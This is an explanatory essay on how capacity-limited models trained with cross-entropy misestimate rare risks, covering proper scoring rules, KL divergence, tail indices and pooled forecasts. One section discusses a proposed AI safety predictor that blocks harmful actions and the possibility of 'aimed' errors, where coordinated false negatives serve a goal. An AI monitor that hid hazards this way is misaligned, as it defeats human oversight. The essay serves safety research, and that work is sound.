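# Where capacity-limited models put their errors under cross-entropy loss

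## What does cross-entropy training ask of a model, and what is a capacity limit?

Cross-entropy loss is the usual training objective for machine-learning models that output probabilities. A weather model gives a probability of rain, and a large language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The loss on each prediction is small if the model gave the actual outcome a high probability and large if it gave it a low one. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss.

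With enough data and training, a sufficiently flexible model trained with cross-entropy learns the true probabilities. A model too small to represent every regularity in its data must make errors somewhere, and it can make large errors on some inputs even when its average loss is low. Where the errors occur depends on the loss, the data and what the model can express. If they occur in rare and dangerous cases, the model can look accurate and still be unsafe to rely on.

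### The loss and its single target

Write p for the true probabilities and q for the model's. Cross-entropy is the average of minus the log of the probability the model gave to what actually happened:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. Suppose rain follows a certain kind of sky on 80% of days, and a model gives rain a probability of 60%. Its loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51 nats, on a rainy day and −log 0.4, or 0.92 nats, on a dry day, for an average of 0.592. A model that gives rain 80% averages 0.500, and an overconfident one that gives 95% averages 0.640.

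No forecast gets below 0.500, and a little algebra shows why. Since −log q equals −log p plus log(p/q), averaging over the true distribution gives

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p||q), where H(p) = −Σ p log p and KL(p||q) = Σ p log(p/q).

H(p) is the entropy of the data, the loss from randomness that no predictor can remove. KL(p||q) is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In the rain example, the loss of 0.592 is the sum of 0.500 of entropy and 0.092 of divergence. The divergence is never negative. Since log t is at most t − 1 for any positive t, −KL(p||q) = Σ p log(q/p) is at most Σ p(q/p − 1), which cannot exceed zero because p and q each add up to one. The divergence is zero only when q equals p for every outcome. Forward KL is therefore the excess loss, meaning the loss above the lowest value any predictor could reach.

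Statisticians call a method of scoring probability forecasts with this property a proper scoring rule. A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities, and the rule is strictly proper if no other report does equally well. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game. Brier's rule, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (coded 1 or 0), is strictly proper. So is the log score, which cross-entropy averages. Some reasonable-looking penalties are not proper. If the penalty were one minus the probability given to the actual outcome, a forecaster facing an 80% chance of rain would do best by forecasting rain with certainty.

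A language model makes a separate forecast for each context, the input on which a prediction is conditioned. Its excess loss is the forward KL averaged over contexts, weighted by how often each context occurs. According to a theorem in Waghmare and Ziegel, the average loss under a strictly proper scoring rule is lowest only when the forecast matches the true conditional distribution in every context, except those with probability zero. So as long as a model can match each context separately, how common each one is doesn't change the forecasts it should make.

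Calibration is a weaker property than truth. Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies over a group of cases, so that it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Someone who knows only that it rains on 30% of days, and forecasts 30% every morning, is perfectly calibrated but can't say whether tomorrow is more likely to be wet than any other day. In the decomposition meteorologists use, expected loss equals miscalibration, minus discrimination (how well the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones), plus the uncertainty of the outcome itself. Perfect calibration brings only the miscalibration term to zero.

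All of this assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. The entropy term is constant because p does not depend on q. If publishing a forecast changes the outcome, the entropy also changes, and a forecaster can improve the score by making the outcome easier to predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) studies this manipulation and constructs scores meant to restore the correct forecast as the target. Training on a fixed body of text avoids the problem because the model's outputs cannot change that text.

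### Covering every hump or settling on one

KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping the arguments gives reverse KL, KL(q||p), which averages log(q/p) over the model's distribution q instead of the data distribution p. Both versions are zero only when q = p, so minimizing either one gives the same result if the model can represent p exactly. When the model can't, the two lead to quite different approximations of p.

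Suppose half the observations come from a bell curve centred at −3 and half from one centred at +3, each with standard deviation 1. The model is a single bell curve with adjustable centre and width. Minimising forward KL matches the model's mean and variance to those of the data, which gives a wide curve centred at 0 with standard deviation 3.16. Minimising reverse KL gives a curve almost identical to one of the original two.

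| | Wide curve over both humps | Narrow curve on one hump |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.46 nats | 8.3 nats |
| Reverse KL | 0.94 nats | 0.69 nats |

The 8.3 comes from the half of the data that the narrow curve treats as nearly impossible. Under reverse KL the abandoned hump costs little, because the average runs over places where the model puts its probability, and a narrow curve puts almost none there. The usual names are mode-covering for the tendency of forward KL training to give some probability to everything the data contain, and mode-seeking for the behaviour under reverse KL. (A mode is a hump, a local peak of the distribution.)

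The wide curve covers both humps, but it peaks at 0, between them, where its probability density is about 28 times that of the data. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes the counterpart in text. A model that gave zero probability to a string in its training data would have infinite loss, but there is no explicit penalty for giving probability to strings that never occur, so the model ends up giving some to gibberish. The penalty is only indirect, since probability given to gibberish is no longer available for real text. Reverse KL would discourage this, but computing it requires the true probability of whatever the model produces, and a dataset supplies only samples. This is a large part of why language models are trained with forward KL.

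### Three sources of error

The wide curve is already the best fit that a single bell curve can give. A bell curve has one hump whatever its centre and width, so 0.46 nats of excess loss would remain even after unlimited data and perfect training, and this remainder is a capacity error. A model's capacity is how much information about the data distribution it can store and use. A capacity-limited model is one that cannot represent the true distribution at any setting of its parameters.

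If only ten observations are available, the sample mean will typically miss 0 by about 1, so the fitted curve will be off-centre. This is estimation error, and it shrinks with more data: with a thousand observations, the typical miss is 0.1. Even with plentiful data, the optimizer might start with the curve centred at 8 and stop after a few steps, well short of the best fit. This is called optimization error, and longer or better training reduces it.

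Cotterell and colleagues list the assumptions under which cross-entropy training recovers the true distribution in the limit: independent samples, a unique best fit, some strong regularity conditions, and a true distribution that belongs to the model's family. They concede that the last assumption arguably fails in practice. When it fails, the best fit is a projection, meaning the member of the family closest to the true distribution, and which member is closest depends on the measure of distance.

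In the strict sense, a capacity limit means that the model family does not contain the true distribution p. Experiments seldom isolate this. Suppose a researcher trains a small and a large network on the same text for the same number of steps, and the small one misses some pattern. It may be that no setting of the small network's weights can express the pattern, or that gradient descent did not find such a setting in the time allowed. If the pattern is rare, the text may also hold too few examples for the small network to learn it, though a larger one can learn from fewer. A flat loss curve does not show that the network has reached its capacity limit, because training can stall well above the lowest loss the weights allow. The cleanest tests use artificial data, where the researcher knows p and can check whether some setting of the parameters reproduces it.

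Theoretical proposals also group capacity with optimization. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) plan a predictor that learns from synthetic data. There can be as much of this data as the budget allows, so only computing power limits the predictor's accuracy. Computing power here includes both the size of the network and the number of synthetic examples it trains on. They expect a network with finite resources to fail in two ways, by missing a whole mode of the target distribution or by finding the mode and getting its shape wrong. Either failure could come from a network that is too small or from one that stopped learning too soon, and the remedies would differ.

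### Which wrong answer is best?

Under a proper scoring rule such as cross-entropy, predicting the true distribution minimizes expected loss. If a model lacks the capacity to represent that distribution, the choice of scoring rule and the frequencies in the data determine which of the distributions it can represent has the lowest expected loss.

When a model cannot output the true probability, the choice of scoring rule can change which forecast is best. Suppose a storm has a true probability of 10% and a restricted model can output only 1% or 20%. Under the log score, the excess loss is 0.144 nats for 1% and 0.037 for 20%, so 20% is better. Under the Brier score, the excess is 0.0081 for 1% and 0.0100 for 20%, so 1% is better. Both rules are strictly proper, so both would favor 10% if the model could output it. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently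 even with an infinite record. *Optimal probabilistic forecasts* (2020), however, restates that when the model is correctly specified, fitting by any proper score gives forecasts that perform equally well in the limit.

*Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification* (Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger, 2015) helps explain the disagreement by considering the different thresholds at which people act on a forecast. A fisherman who might lose a boat stays ashore once the chance of a storm passes 25%, while a restaurant owner who would lose customers by cutting staff does not cut staff until it passes 75%. For two-outcome events, every proper scoring rule amounts to a weighted average of the losses that such users suffer from acting wrongly. Brier's rule weights all thresholds equally. The log score weights a threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), so a user who acts at 1% counts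 about 25 times as much as one who acts at 50%. In the storm example, someone with a threshold of 5% should act but will not if the forecast is 1%, and the log score penalizes that error heavily.

The log score, however, weights false negatives (harmful cases that a model rates as safe) and false alarms equally. Elliott and colleagues object that this may be the wrong balance where public safety is at stake, as when an agency screens imported species that might turn invasive. They also find conditions under which a misspecified model gives the same forecast whichever scoring rule is used to fit it, but these conditions require symmetries in the data that they call quite restrictive.

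Patton (2014), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, finds that every loss function suited to forecasting an average ranks competing models the same way if the models are correct, free of estimation error and built on nested information (one forecaster knows everything the other knows). If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the choice of loss here too. In US inflation data, professional forecasters beat a survey of consumers under squared error, but the order reverses under another loss that is equally valid for averages and penalizes errors in one direction more heavily. Estimation error can therefore make the choice of loss matter, just as a capacity limit can, but more data can reduce estimation error, while no amount of data removes a capacity limit.

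The frequencies in the data matter just as much. If the left of the two humps holds 90% of the observations, the mean of the best single curve under forward KL moves to −2.4 and its standard deviation narrows to 2.06. The curve then has 52% of the correct density at the centre of the common hump and 16% at the centre of the rare one, compared with 40% at both when the humps were equal. Changing only the proportions therefore makes the relative distortion greater at the rare hump.

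### Unstructured, structured and aimed error

Errors also differ in their pattern. Unstructured error has no predictable location or direction and is independent from case to case, like the noise in a good thermometer. Structured error has a location or direction that someone could predict from the data, the loss and the model class. The wide curve's error is structured because a single bell curve that must cover two humps will predictably put too much probability in the middle. Aimed error is selected for its consequences in the world. A forecaster who understates the chance of a bank run to prevent one makes an aimed error, and so would a developer who kept whichever version of a model had produced the most agreeable results after release.

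Capacity error is structured almost by definition, since the best fit within a restricted family follows from the family, the loss and the data. Estimation error depends on which sample happens to be drawn, but it can be structured too, because shared parameters turn one chance deviation into many related errors. For example, if a fitted curve's centre is too far to the right by chance, the curve overstates the probability of nearly everything on its right flank. Errors are therefore strictly independent from case to case less often than the word "noise" suggests.

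The difference between structured and unstructured errors matters for proposals to build AI that only predicts and pursues no goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a system, which would, among other things, estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and block the action if the estimate is too high. The paper accepts that the system will sometimes be wrong through lack of data or computing power, and its argument does not cover harms from honest but uncoordinated mistakes. The danger it addresses requires many false negatives that fit together, and it argues that training is unlikely to produce such a pattern if it never rewards a prediction for its effects in the world. This is an argument against errors that serve a goal, and it is strongest if the remaining errors are unstructured, because independent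 mistakes seldom fit together. Structured errors can fit together without any goal, since a model that cannot represent some kind of hazard may underestimate it every time it appears.

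## How much does a mistake about a rare event cost under cross-entropy?

A model that gives a one-in-a-million accident a probability of one in a billion is wrong by a factor of a thousand, yet its average loss hardly changes. Cross-entropy averages the loss over the outcomes that occur, so an error about an event counts roughly in proportion to how often the event happens. A large underestimate of a rare event's probability also adds far less loss than an overestimate by the same factor.

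### The cost of being wrong by a factor

Let d be the true probability of the event and q the probability the model gives it. With only two outcomes, event and no event, the excess loss is

kl(d, q) = d ln(d/q) + (1 − d) ln((1 − d)/(1 − q))

Suppose the model underestimates the event by a factor r, so that q = d/r. Each time the event happens, the model's loss is ln r higher than that of a forecaster who knows d, which adds d ln r to the average. The rest of the time the model does slightly better than that forecaster, because it gave a little more probability to nothing happening. For small d this saves about d − d/r. The net cost is

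d(ln r − 1 + 1/r).

If the model overestimates by a factor r instead, so that q = rd, it saves ln r each time the event happens and pays about rd − d for the cases in which it does not. The net cost is

d(r − 1 − ln r).

The second formula also needs rd to be small. For an event with a true probability of one in a million, the costs in millionths of a nat are:

| Factor r | Underestimated by r | Overestimated by r |
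|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.0044 | 0.0047 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 94 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 990 |

Small underestimates and overestimates of a rare event's probability add about the same loss. As the error gets larger, the added loss grows with the logarithm of the factor for an underestimate and with the factor itself for an overestimate. Underestimating the probability a thousandfold therefore adds less loss (5.9) than overestimating it tenfold (6.7). An underestimate increases the loss only when the event happens, which is rare, while an overestimate takes probability away from everything else and slightly increases the loss on nearly every prediction.

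These amounts are tiny compared with the loss from ordinary errors. Forecasting 50.17% for a fair coin adds 5.9 millionths of a nat to the loss, the same amount as the thousandfold error about the accident. A model with room to correct only one of these errors would reduce its loss equally by correcting either.

The event may also be rare because its context is rare. Suppose one context in a million makes a harmful outcome certain, but the model gives that outcome a probability of one in a thousand. The error adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, to the loss in that context, but only 6.9 millionths of a nat to the average loss.

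Sometimes, however, underestimates add more loss than overestimates. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, compare overestimating a parameter by some factor with underestimating it by the same factor. For the rate of a Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent events occur in a fixed period, the log score penalizes overestimates more. The two formulas above are exact in that case. For the width of a bell curve, the log score penalizes underestimates more. A forecast with half the true variance adds 0.153 nats of loss, and one with double the true variance adds 0.097. A curve that is too narrow underestimates the probability of all values far out in both tails, by factors that grow without limit, and those losses add up. Which direction adds less loss therefore depends on the errors that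 the model's form allows. For real forecasts of Covid-19 deaths, which have a long right tail, Buchweitz and colleagues find that the log score penalizes a forecast shifted down by one unit less than one shifted up by the same amount.

### Other scoring rules near zero

Under the Brier score, the excess loss is the squared difference (d − q)². If an event has a true probability of d = 10⁻⁶ and a model calls it impossible (q = 0), the excess loss is d² = 10⁻¹², the most that underestimating the event can add. Doubling the event's probability adds the same loss, as does an error of 10⁻⁶ in the probability that a fair coin lands heads. Cross-entropy is much more sensitive to errors about rare events, and its good reputation for handling them comes partly from this comparison.

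*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) explains that, for small errors, the expected added loss is about half the squared error times a penalty that depends on the true probability, p. These penalties correspond to the weights that Elliott and colleagues place on thresholds for action. The penalty is constant for the Brier score and 1/(p(1 − p)) for the log score, so the log score's penalty is 250,000 times as large at one in a million as at one half. The spherical score, another proper rule, has a penalty that is largest at one half and about a third of that size near zero. Despite the log score's large penalty, underestimating a rare event's probability, d, adds little expected loss, because the estimate can't be too low by more than d. Multiplying a squared error of about d² by a penalty of about 1/d gives an added loss of about d.

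*Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) uses such penalties to give a general description of proper scoring rules for two-outcome events. Any positive weight function that stays finite away from zero and one gives a strictly proper rule, so a strictly proper rule can be more sensitive to rare events than cross-entropy. One example, which Buja and colleagues derive from boosting (a method that builds a classifier by adding up many simple ones), has a weight that grows like t^(−3/2) as the probability t approaches zero.

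Parulekar and Liu (2026) show in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that, with a weight of t^(−α), the penalty for misestimating a rare event by a given factor scales as d^(2−α). At α = 3/2, an overestimate and an underestimate by the same factor receive the same penalty. The overestimate receives the larger penalty when α is below 3/2, and the underestimate does when α is above it. Cross-entropy behaves like α = 1 near zero, so it penalizes overestimates more.

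| Rule | Weight near zero | Tenfold underestimate | Tenfold overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | constant | 0.81d² | 81d² |
| Cross-entropy | 1/t | 1.4d | 6.7d |
| Boosting loss | 1/t^(3/2) | 1.5√d | 1.5√d |
| Itakura–Saito | 1/t² | 6.7 | 1.4 |

The Itakura–Saito loss, in the last row, depends only on the ratio of the true to the estimated probability. It swaps cross-entropy's penalties for overestimates and underestimates and removes the factor d, so a tenfold error in a given direction has the same penalty however rare the event is. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) uses it for this reason to grade methods that estimate how often a language model will output a particular unlikely token.

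The choice of rule for penalizing errors can decide which method looks best. Parulekar and Liu tested estimators on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with target tokens whose probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Their method usually did better when the rule penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. An older method that tends to overestimate could do better under rules that penalize underestimates heavily. They suggest values of α between 3 and 6 for audits of catastrophic risk.

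Grading is easier than training here, because the grader can compare each estimate with a known probability, while a training loss must be computed from individual outcomes. A condition in Buja and colleagues implies that a weight growing as fast as 1/t² makes the loss on individual outcomes unbounded below. On any sample in which the event does not occur, a model could then lower its loss without limit by pushing the event's probability toward zero. Steep weights that avoid this problem have another drawback. Buja and colleagues warn that when a simple model cannot fit the probabilities everywhere, a rule that stresses both extremes can leave it classifying badly at both. They recommend putting the weight near the threshold at which someone will act, and expect this to help inflexible models most.

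### Does mode-covering protect rare events?

A model trained with forward KL can greatly underestimate the probability of a rare event with little effect on its average loss. The loss is infinite if the model assigns zero probability to something that happens, but language models ordinarily compute their probabilities with a function that never outputs zero. Above zero, the loss grows slowly as the assigned probability shrinks. When an event happens, the loss is 20.7 nats if the model gave it a probability of one in a billion, and 230 nats if the model gave it 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If the event really happens once in a million cases, lowering its assigned probability from one in a billion to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ adds only 0.0002 nats to the average loss.

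If the hump at +3 in the earlier two-hump example holds only one observation in a million, the best single bell curve under forward KL has its centre at −2.999994 and a standard deviation of 1.000018, so it is almost exactly the common hump alone. Its density at the centre of the rare hump is about one sixty-seventh of the correct value, but the excess loss is only 4.4 millionths of a nat. How well the best fit under forward KL covers a mode therefore depends on the mode's share of the data.

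Statisticians disagree about whether the infinite penalty is desirable. As Buchweitz and colleagues recount, Benedetti (2010) argues that it makes forecasters consider every possible event carefully, however unlikely. Selten (1998) objects to the penalty because tiny probabilities are hard to assign, and forecasters may pick them arbitrarily just to avoid an infinite loss. The formulas support a weaker version of Benedetti's point, which is that the penalty strongly discourages forecasters from assigning any event zero probability, though it gives them very little reason to estimate small probabilities accurately.

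Removing the infinite penalty can make matters worse. *AlphaBet* (2026), a study of language-model agents that forecast events, considers a log score with a floor, so that any probability below 0.001 scores as if it were 0.001. This score is no longer proper. Suppose an event's true probability is one in a million. Forecasts of zero and one in a million score the same if the event happens, but zero scores slightly better if it doesn't. Forecasting zero therefore has a better expected score than forecasting the true probability, and the same is true for every event rarer than about 0.27%. The Brier score needs no floor and remains proper, though it gives almost no reward for accuracy at such low probabilities.

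### What a small excess loss rules out

The formulas also work in reverse. Suppose someone knows a model's excess loss and wants to know how wrong the model could be about a particular event. The tool for this is the data-processing inequality, which states that merging outcomes into groups cannot increase the KL divergence. If all outcomes merge into two groups, those in which event A happens and those in which it does not, then

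kl(p(A), q(A)) ≤ KL(p||q).

Take an excess loss of 0.01 nats. That is small: a forecaster who says 74% when the true chance of rain is 80% has about the same excess. Solving for the lowest and highest values of q(A) that satisfy the inequality gives these limits:

| True probability | Lowest possible model probability | Highest possible model probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3% | 14.8% |
| 1% | 0.16% | 3.1% |
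| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 60 million | 1.4% |
| 1 in a million | below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰ | 1.0% |

For a common event, the loss figure meaningfully limits the error in the model's probability. For a 1-in-1,000 event, the model could still underestimate the probability about 60,000-fold, but could overestimate it only about 14-fold. For a one-in-a-million event, the loss figure puts practically no lower limit on the model's probability. A model would reach these limits exactly if it had the wrong total probability for A but the right relative probabilities among the outcomes inside A and among those outside it.

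The table gives the limits set by an excess loss of 0.01 nats, but a trained model may be nowhere near them. A model reaches the lower limit only if all of its excess loss comes from the one rare event. A real model might instead have the same 0.01 nats spread over thousands of small errors in common cases and be roughly right about the rare one. Both models have the same loss, so finding out which is closer to the truth requires evidence about how models learn, or measuring the model's error on the rare event directly.

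Excess loss is also hard to measure. A developer observes the total loss, which includes the entropy of the data, and nobody knows the exact entropy of natural text. An uncertainty of 0.01 nats in that entropy would hide the excess losses in the last two rows of the table.

### From probabilities to expected harm

People who rely on a forecast usually care about harm as well as probability. Pinsker's inequality gives a simple limit. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) states it with KL divergence in bits, and in nats it becomes

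|p(A) − q(A)| ≤ √(KL(p||q)/2)

for every event A. At 0.01 nats, no event's probability can be off by more than 7.1 percentage points. If harm lies between zero and some worst case B, the model's expected harm differs from the true expected harm by at most B√(KL/2).

This bound is useful when B is modest. If the worst possible outcome costs $1,000, an excess loss of 0.01 nats limits the error in expected cost to $71. Suppose instead that an accident costs $1 billion and has a probability of one in a million, so its true expected cost is $1,000. A model that underestimates the probability a thousandfold puts the expected cost at $1, yet its excess loss is only 5.9 millionths of a nat. For that excess loss, Pinsker's inequality guarantees only that the error in expected cost is below about $1.7 million, which is 1,700 times the true expected cost.

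*Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) builds on a sharper inequality, a version of the data-processing inequality that applies to averages as well as events. For harm between zero and B, expected harm divided by B replaces the event's probability, and the limits in the last table still apply. If the true expected harm is a tenth of the worst case, a model with an excess loss of 0.01 nats estimates it to within a factor of about 1.6. If it is a thousandth of the worst case, a model with the same excess loss can understate it 60,000-fold. A small excess loss is therefore reassuring only if the worst case is not many times larger than the average.

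If harm has no upper limit, a small excess loss does not limit the error in expected harm. The loss does not depend on the size of the harm, so making the accident ten times as harmful multiplies the error in expected harm by ten and leaves the excess loss unchanged.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a related result about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward outputs that people are likely to rate highly. Developers often add a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, hoping to limit the damage from errors in the learned reward. If those errors are heavy-tailed, so that very large ones are not exponentially rare, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty but are no more useful than the original model. The mathematics is close to the forecasting case, with the new policy as the true distribution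 and the original model as the forecast. In both cases, a small divergence allows a large change in the average of a heavy-tailed quantity. The result is more favourable when the errors are light-tailed, as they appeared to be in the existing reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured.

### Tail properties that no proper score can separate

For quantities with no natural maximum, such as flood damage or deaths in an epidemic, the probability of any one fixed event may matter less than how quickly the chance of ever larger outcomes falls. Statisticians summarize this with the extreme value index. The index is zero for an exponential tail, 1/2 if the chance of exceeding x falls like 1/x², and 1 if it falls like 1/x, a tail heavy enough to make the average infinite.

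Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that under any proper scoring rule, a forecast can have a tail index far from the true one and still score almost as well as the true distribution. They prove this by mixing the true distribution G with a heavier-tailed distribution F. S(F, G) denotes the expected loss from forecasting F when the truth is G.

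1. Form the mixture M = (1 − λ)G + λF, where λ is a small share such as one in a million.
2. Far enough out, F's heavier tail dominates the mixture however small λ is. M therefore has the extreme value index of F.
3. Expected loss is an average over the true distribution, so if M were the truth, the expected loss from forecasting M would split into two parts: S(M, M) = (1 − λ)S(M, G) + λS(M, F).
4. Because the rule is proper, G cannot beat M when M is the truth, so S(M, M) ≤ S(G, M). For the same reason M cannot beat F when F is the truth, so S(M, F) ≥ S(F, F).
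5. Combining these gives S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ (λ/(1 − λ)) × (S(G, F) − S(F, F)).

The last bracket does not depend on λ and is finite under the theorem's assumptions. Shrinking λ therefore brings the score of M arbitrarily close to the score of the truth, even though M's index stays wrong.

Cross-entropy allows a shorter proof. The mixture gives every outcome at least 1 − λ times its true probability density, so its excess loss is at most −ln(1 − λ), or about λ for small λ. If the truth is an exponential distribution with mean 1, mixing in one part in a million of a distribution whose tail probability falls like 1/x adds at most about a millionth of a nat to the loss. The resulting forecast has an infinite mean and assigns a probability of about 10⁻⁸ to outcomes above 100, when the true probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

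That forecast is too pessimistic. One that is too optimistic can add just as little to the loss. Suppose flood damage exceeds x units with probability 1/x² in all but one flood in a million, and with probability 1/x in the remaining one. A forecaster who leaves out the second kind of flood has an excess loss of at most 0.31 millionths of a nat. Yet the forecast mean is 2 units, while the true mean is infinite, and the forecast probability of damage above a billion units is a thousand times too low. Cross-entropy does penalize a cruder forecast with an exponential tail, whose expected loss would be infinite. But that expected loss is a poor guide to the loss on a sample of 10,000 floods, which has about a 1% chance of containing even one flood of the second kind.

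Asking forecasters for only the index, instead of a whole distribution, does not avoid the problem. Suppose some score made the true index the unique best report. As the truth shifts gradually from G to F, the difference in expected score between reporting G's index and reporting F's changes linearly from one sign to the other, so the two reports tie at some mixture. But every mixture has F's index, so reporting F's index should be strictly better there, which contradicts the tie. Some other quantities without such a score can be calculated from quantities that have one, as the variance can from the mean and the mean square. Brehmer and Strokorb show that under mild conditions no finite set of quantities that have such scores determines the extreme value index.

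Giving more weight to extreme outcomes does not help either, because the theorem also covers weighted scores, as long as they are proper. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to whole classes of scoring rules used together, and uses separate checks designed for tails instead.

Under the theorem, the true distribution still has the lowest expected score, but a nearly perfect score does not guarantee a nearly correct tail. The data-processing limits still apply to the chance of exceeding any fixed level, though they are weak for rare events. Forecasts of high quantiles, such as the flood level with a 1% chance of occurring in a year, can still be scored. So can forecasts of the average loss beyond such a quantile, if the forecaster also reports the quantile. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that people often want to know these quantities,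 and that the index is mainly a tool for extrapolating to them.

Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, think the result is a weaker objection to scoring extremes than it first appears. The same mixing argument applies to the variance, since adding a tiny share of a sufficiently spread-out distribution can give a forecast any variance while barely changing its score, yet people still score ordinary forecasts. To predict the largest rainfall of the year, one can collect past yearly maxima, fit a distribution to them and score it in the usual way. The limit they identify comes from the data. When n times λ is small, a sample of n observations will probably contain nothing from the heavy component, and no scoring method can then tell the mixture from the distribution without it.

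## When a model cannot tell situations apart, which risks does it get wrong, and in which direction?

A model that gives the same forecast in safe and dangerous situations overestimates the risk in the safe ones and underestimates it in the dangerous ones. Giving one prediction to contexts whose true probabilities differ is called pooling. Under cross-entropy, the best pooled prediction is the average of the true probabilities, weighted by how often each context occurs, so rare contexts get a prediction that mostly suits common ones.

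### One forecast for many contexts

Suppose context i makes up a share wᵢ of the pool and carries a true risk pᵢ, and the model must give every context the same risk q. The average loss is

−Σ wᵢ [pᵢ ln q + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − q)] = −[p̄ ln q + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − q)], where p̄ = Σ wᵢpᵢ.

The right-hand side is the expected loss from forecasting q for a single event of probability p̄. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so this loss is lowest at q = p̄. The same algebra works for forecasts with many outcomes. The excess loss from pooling is the average of KL(pᵢ||p̄) over the contexts.

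Take a model that estimates the chance that a requested action will cause an accident. In 99.9% of contexts the risk is 0.0001, and in the other 0.1% it is 0.5. If the model cannot tell them apart, its best forecast is

q = 0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0006.

In a million requests, the model predicts 600 accidents, and about 600 happen. Of these, 500 happen in the 1,000 dangerous contexts, where the forecast is about 830 times too low. In the other 999,000 contexts, it is 6 times too high. Every request gets the same forecast of 0.06%, so an operator who blocks requests above a set forecast will block either all of them or none. If the model could tell the two kinds of context apart, the operator could prevent 500 accidents by blocking 1,000 requests.

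Pooling adds about 0.0033 nats per request, as much as forecasting 54% for a fair coin. How much this matters depends on what else the model has to learn. The unavoidable loss on this question is only 0.0017 nats, so pooling roughly triples the loss, and training on only these requests would strongly favor separating the contexts. If such requests make up one in 10,000 of a general model's predictions, separating them saves only about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ nats per prediction.

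Pooling can understate the risk in context i by a factor of at most 1/wᵢ, because p̄ is at least wᵢpᵢ. For the dangerous contexts here, that limit is 1,000. Pooling can overstate a risk by any factor. If the common contexts carried no risk, for example, the model would still give them 0.0005.

Pooling can also come from missing information. If the request leaves out whatever distinguishes the dangerous contexts, 0.0006 is the true probability given the request, and no model, however large, could do better with the same information.

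### Calibrated but wrong

The pooled forecast is perfectly calibrated, since accidents follow 0.06% of the requests that receive a forecast of 0.06%. Statisticians call the excess loss that remains after perfect calibration the grouping loss. Recalibration can't reduce it, because recalibration changes equal forecasts in the same way, and the pooled contexts all have the same forecast.

The grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody observes the true probabilities. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) estimate a lower bound by collecting cases with similar confidence, splitting them into regions according to the network's internal features, and comparing how often the network is right in each region. They tested 15 image classifiers on unusual pictures, such as paintings, toys and tattoos of familiar objects, and most showed substantial grouping loss.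 Even after recalibration, one network was strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another.

On ordinary photographs like those in the training data, there was little or no grouping loss. A language model that sorted questions by topic showed the same pattern, with grouping loss on new topics but no detectable loss on the topics used in training. These results are somewhat reassuring about familiar data, but the method averages over whole regions, so a dangerous subset containing one case in a thousand would barely change a region's average.

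### When rare cases are the harmless ones

The error reverses direction if most contexts are dangerous. Suppose 99.9% of the contexts in a pool carry a risk of 0.5 and 0.1% carry a risk of 0.0001. The best shared forecast is 0.4995, which is almost exactly right for the common contexts and about 5,000 times too high for the rare low-risk ones. Sharing one forecast raises the average loss by 0.0007 nats per request, even less than in the previous example.

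In general, when a model gives one forecast to all the contexts it can't tell apart, the forecast is too low for every context riskier than the group's average and too high for every safer one. The direction of the error therefore depends on the other contexts in the group. The model overestimates the risk from a pharmacist who asks about lethal doses if most people who use the same words mean harm, and it underestimates the risk from a poisoner who asks an ordinary cooking question. A single model can make both errors, so counting its false alarms doesn't show whether it also misses dangers.

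### What the best fit gets right

Few models give the same forecast in every situation. Most can adjust their forecasts along some features but not others, and we can find the effect of these adjustments by setting the derivative of the loss to zero.

For an event that either happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0), a network typically computes a score z and converts it to a probability q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss is ln(1 + eᶻ) − yz, and its derivative with respect to z is q − y. By the chain rule, changing a parameter θⱼ changes the average loss at the rate E[(q − y) ∂z/∂θⱼ]. At a minimum this rate is zero for every parameter:

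E[(y − q) ∂z/∂θⱼ] = 0.

This is the first-order condition. In logistic regression, z is a constant plus a weighted sum of features xⱼ, so ∂z/∂θⱼ is xⱼ, and the errors y − q average to zero when multiplied by any feature. The constant makes the average forecast match the observed frequency overall, and a yes-or-no feature makes it match among the cases that have the feature. Pooling is the special case in which the model can adjust only the constant.

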